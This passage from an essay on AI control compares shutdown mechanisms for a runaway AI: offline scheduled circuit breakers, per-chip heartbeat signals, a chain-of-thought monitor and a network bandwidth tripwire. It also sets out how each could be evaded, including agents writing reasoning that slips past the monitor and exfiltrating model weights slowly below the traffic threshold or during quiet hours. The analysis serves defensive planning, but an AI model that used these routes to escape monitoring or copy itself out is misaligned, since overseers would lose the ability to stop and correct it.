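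Rosenfeld (2026), in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, avoids the measurement problem by triggering breakers on a schedule. He proposes fitting simple mechanical breakers, with no internet connection, to the power inputs of every large data centre, internet provider, mobile carrier and major network switch. Once a week, at the same moment worldwide, each breaker would cut its site's power unless the human operator there had acted to prevent it within the previous three hours. An international body would set the standards, and countries would enforce them through national laws and inspections.

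The proposal has several strengths. An agent can't hack a device that has no connection, and a technician can test the breaker by letting it trip. Backup power doesn't defeat the breakers if they are downstream of the batteries and generators. The power would also go off by default if people couldn't decide whether to act. Rosenfeld suggests that an AI that knew about the breakers might hesitate to eliminate the people it needed to keep the power on.

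Its main weakness is that the breaker responds to the operator, not to the AI. In the white paper's scenario, the firm's logs looked normal for weeks, so the operators would have renewed the power every time. Even if they had perfect information, an emergency that began just after a renewal could continue for almost seven days.

Operators who forgot to renew would cause nuisance trips. If the system covered 10,000 sites and operators missed one renewal in 1,000, ten sites would lose power every week, all at the same moment. A large shutdown would also disturb the grid, as the data centres in Virginia did. Owners would soon want to automate the renewals, which would defeat their purpose.

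Including internet providers and network switches makes the system more effective against an AI that has spread, but also much more damaging to everyone else. Rosenfeld accepts that older broadcast systems would have to work during a shutdown. He also concedes that people might not foresee an emergency or follow the procedure, and that AIs might eventually gain the physical means to keep the power on. He suggests starting with cryptographically protected software switches, but these would lack much of the independence that makes the breakers attractive.

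Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested a faster version to Hall. Each data centre chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. This could stop particular chips without blacking out a building, and it would work even if the building were running on generators. But software would have to send each chip's 1,440 messages a day, so stopping the chips would still depend on someone noticing the problem and turning that software off.

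OpenAI is working on a trigger that responds to the AI's behaviour. Axios reports that the company overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face incident, aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An AI monitor checks the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. This could detect a harmful plan that wouldn't show up on a meter. But the monitor is also a learned model, and an agent might learn to write reasoning that doesn't trigger it.

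If a model tries to copy itself out of a data centre, the amount of data leaving the building increases measurably. Suppose a site sends text to 100,000 people at 200 bytes per second each, for a total of 20 megabytes per second. If the model's files take up 1 terabyte, sending them out in an hour would add about 280 megabytes per second, which is easy to distinguish from normal traffic. Suppose a device disconnected the network when traffic reached 22 megabytes per second. To avoid triggering it, the model would have to copy its files at less than 2 megabytes per second, which would take almost six days or longer.

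Like a relay, such a device would apply a fixed limit to a quantity it measured itself. It would disconnect the data link and leave the power on, which avoids the trouble with batteries and generators. It would be less useful at a site that sends out video, where normal traffic could hide a copy of the agent, or if the agent could send its files out unnoticed during quiet hours. It wouldn't help if copies already ran elsewhere, or if the agent did harm through short messages, since a few kilobytes can be enough to break into another company's computers.
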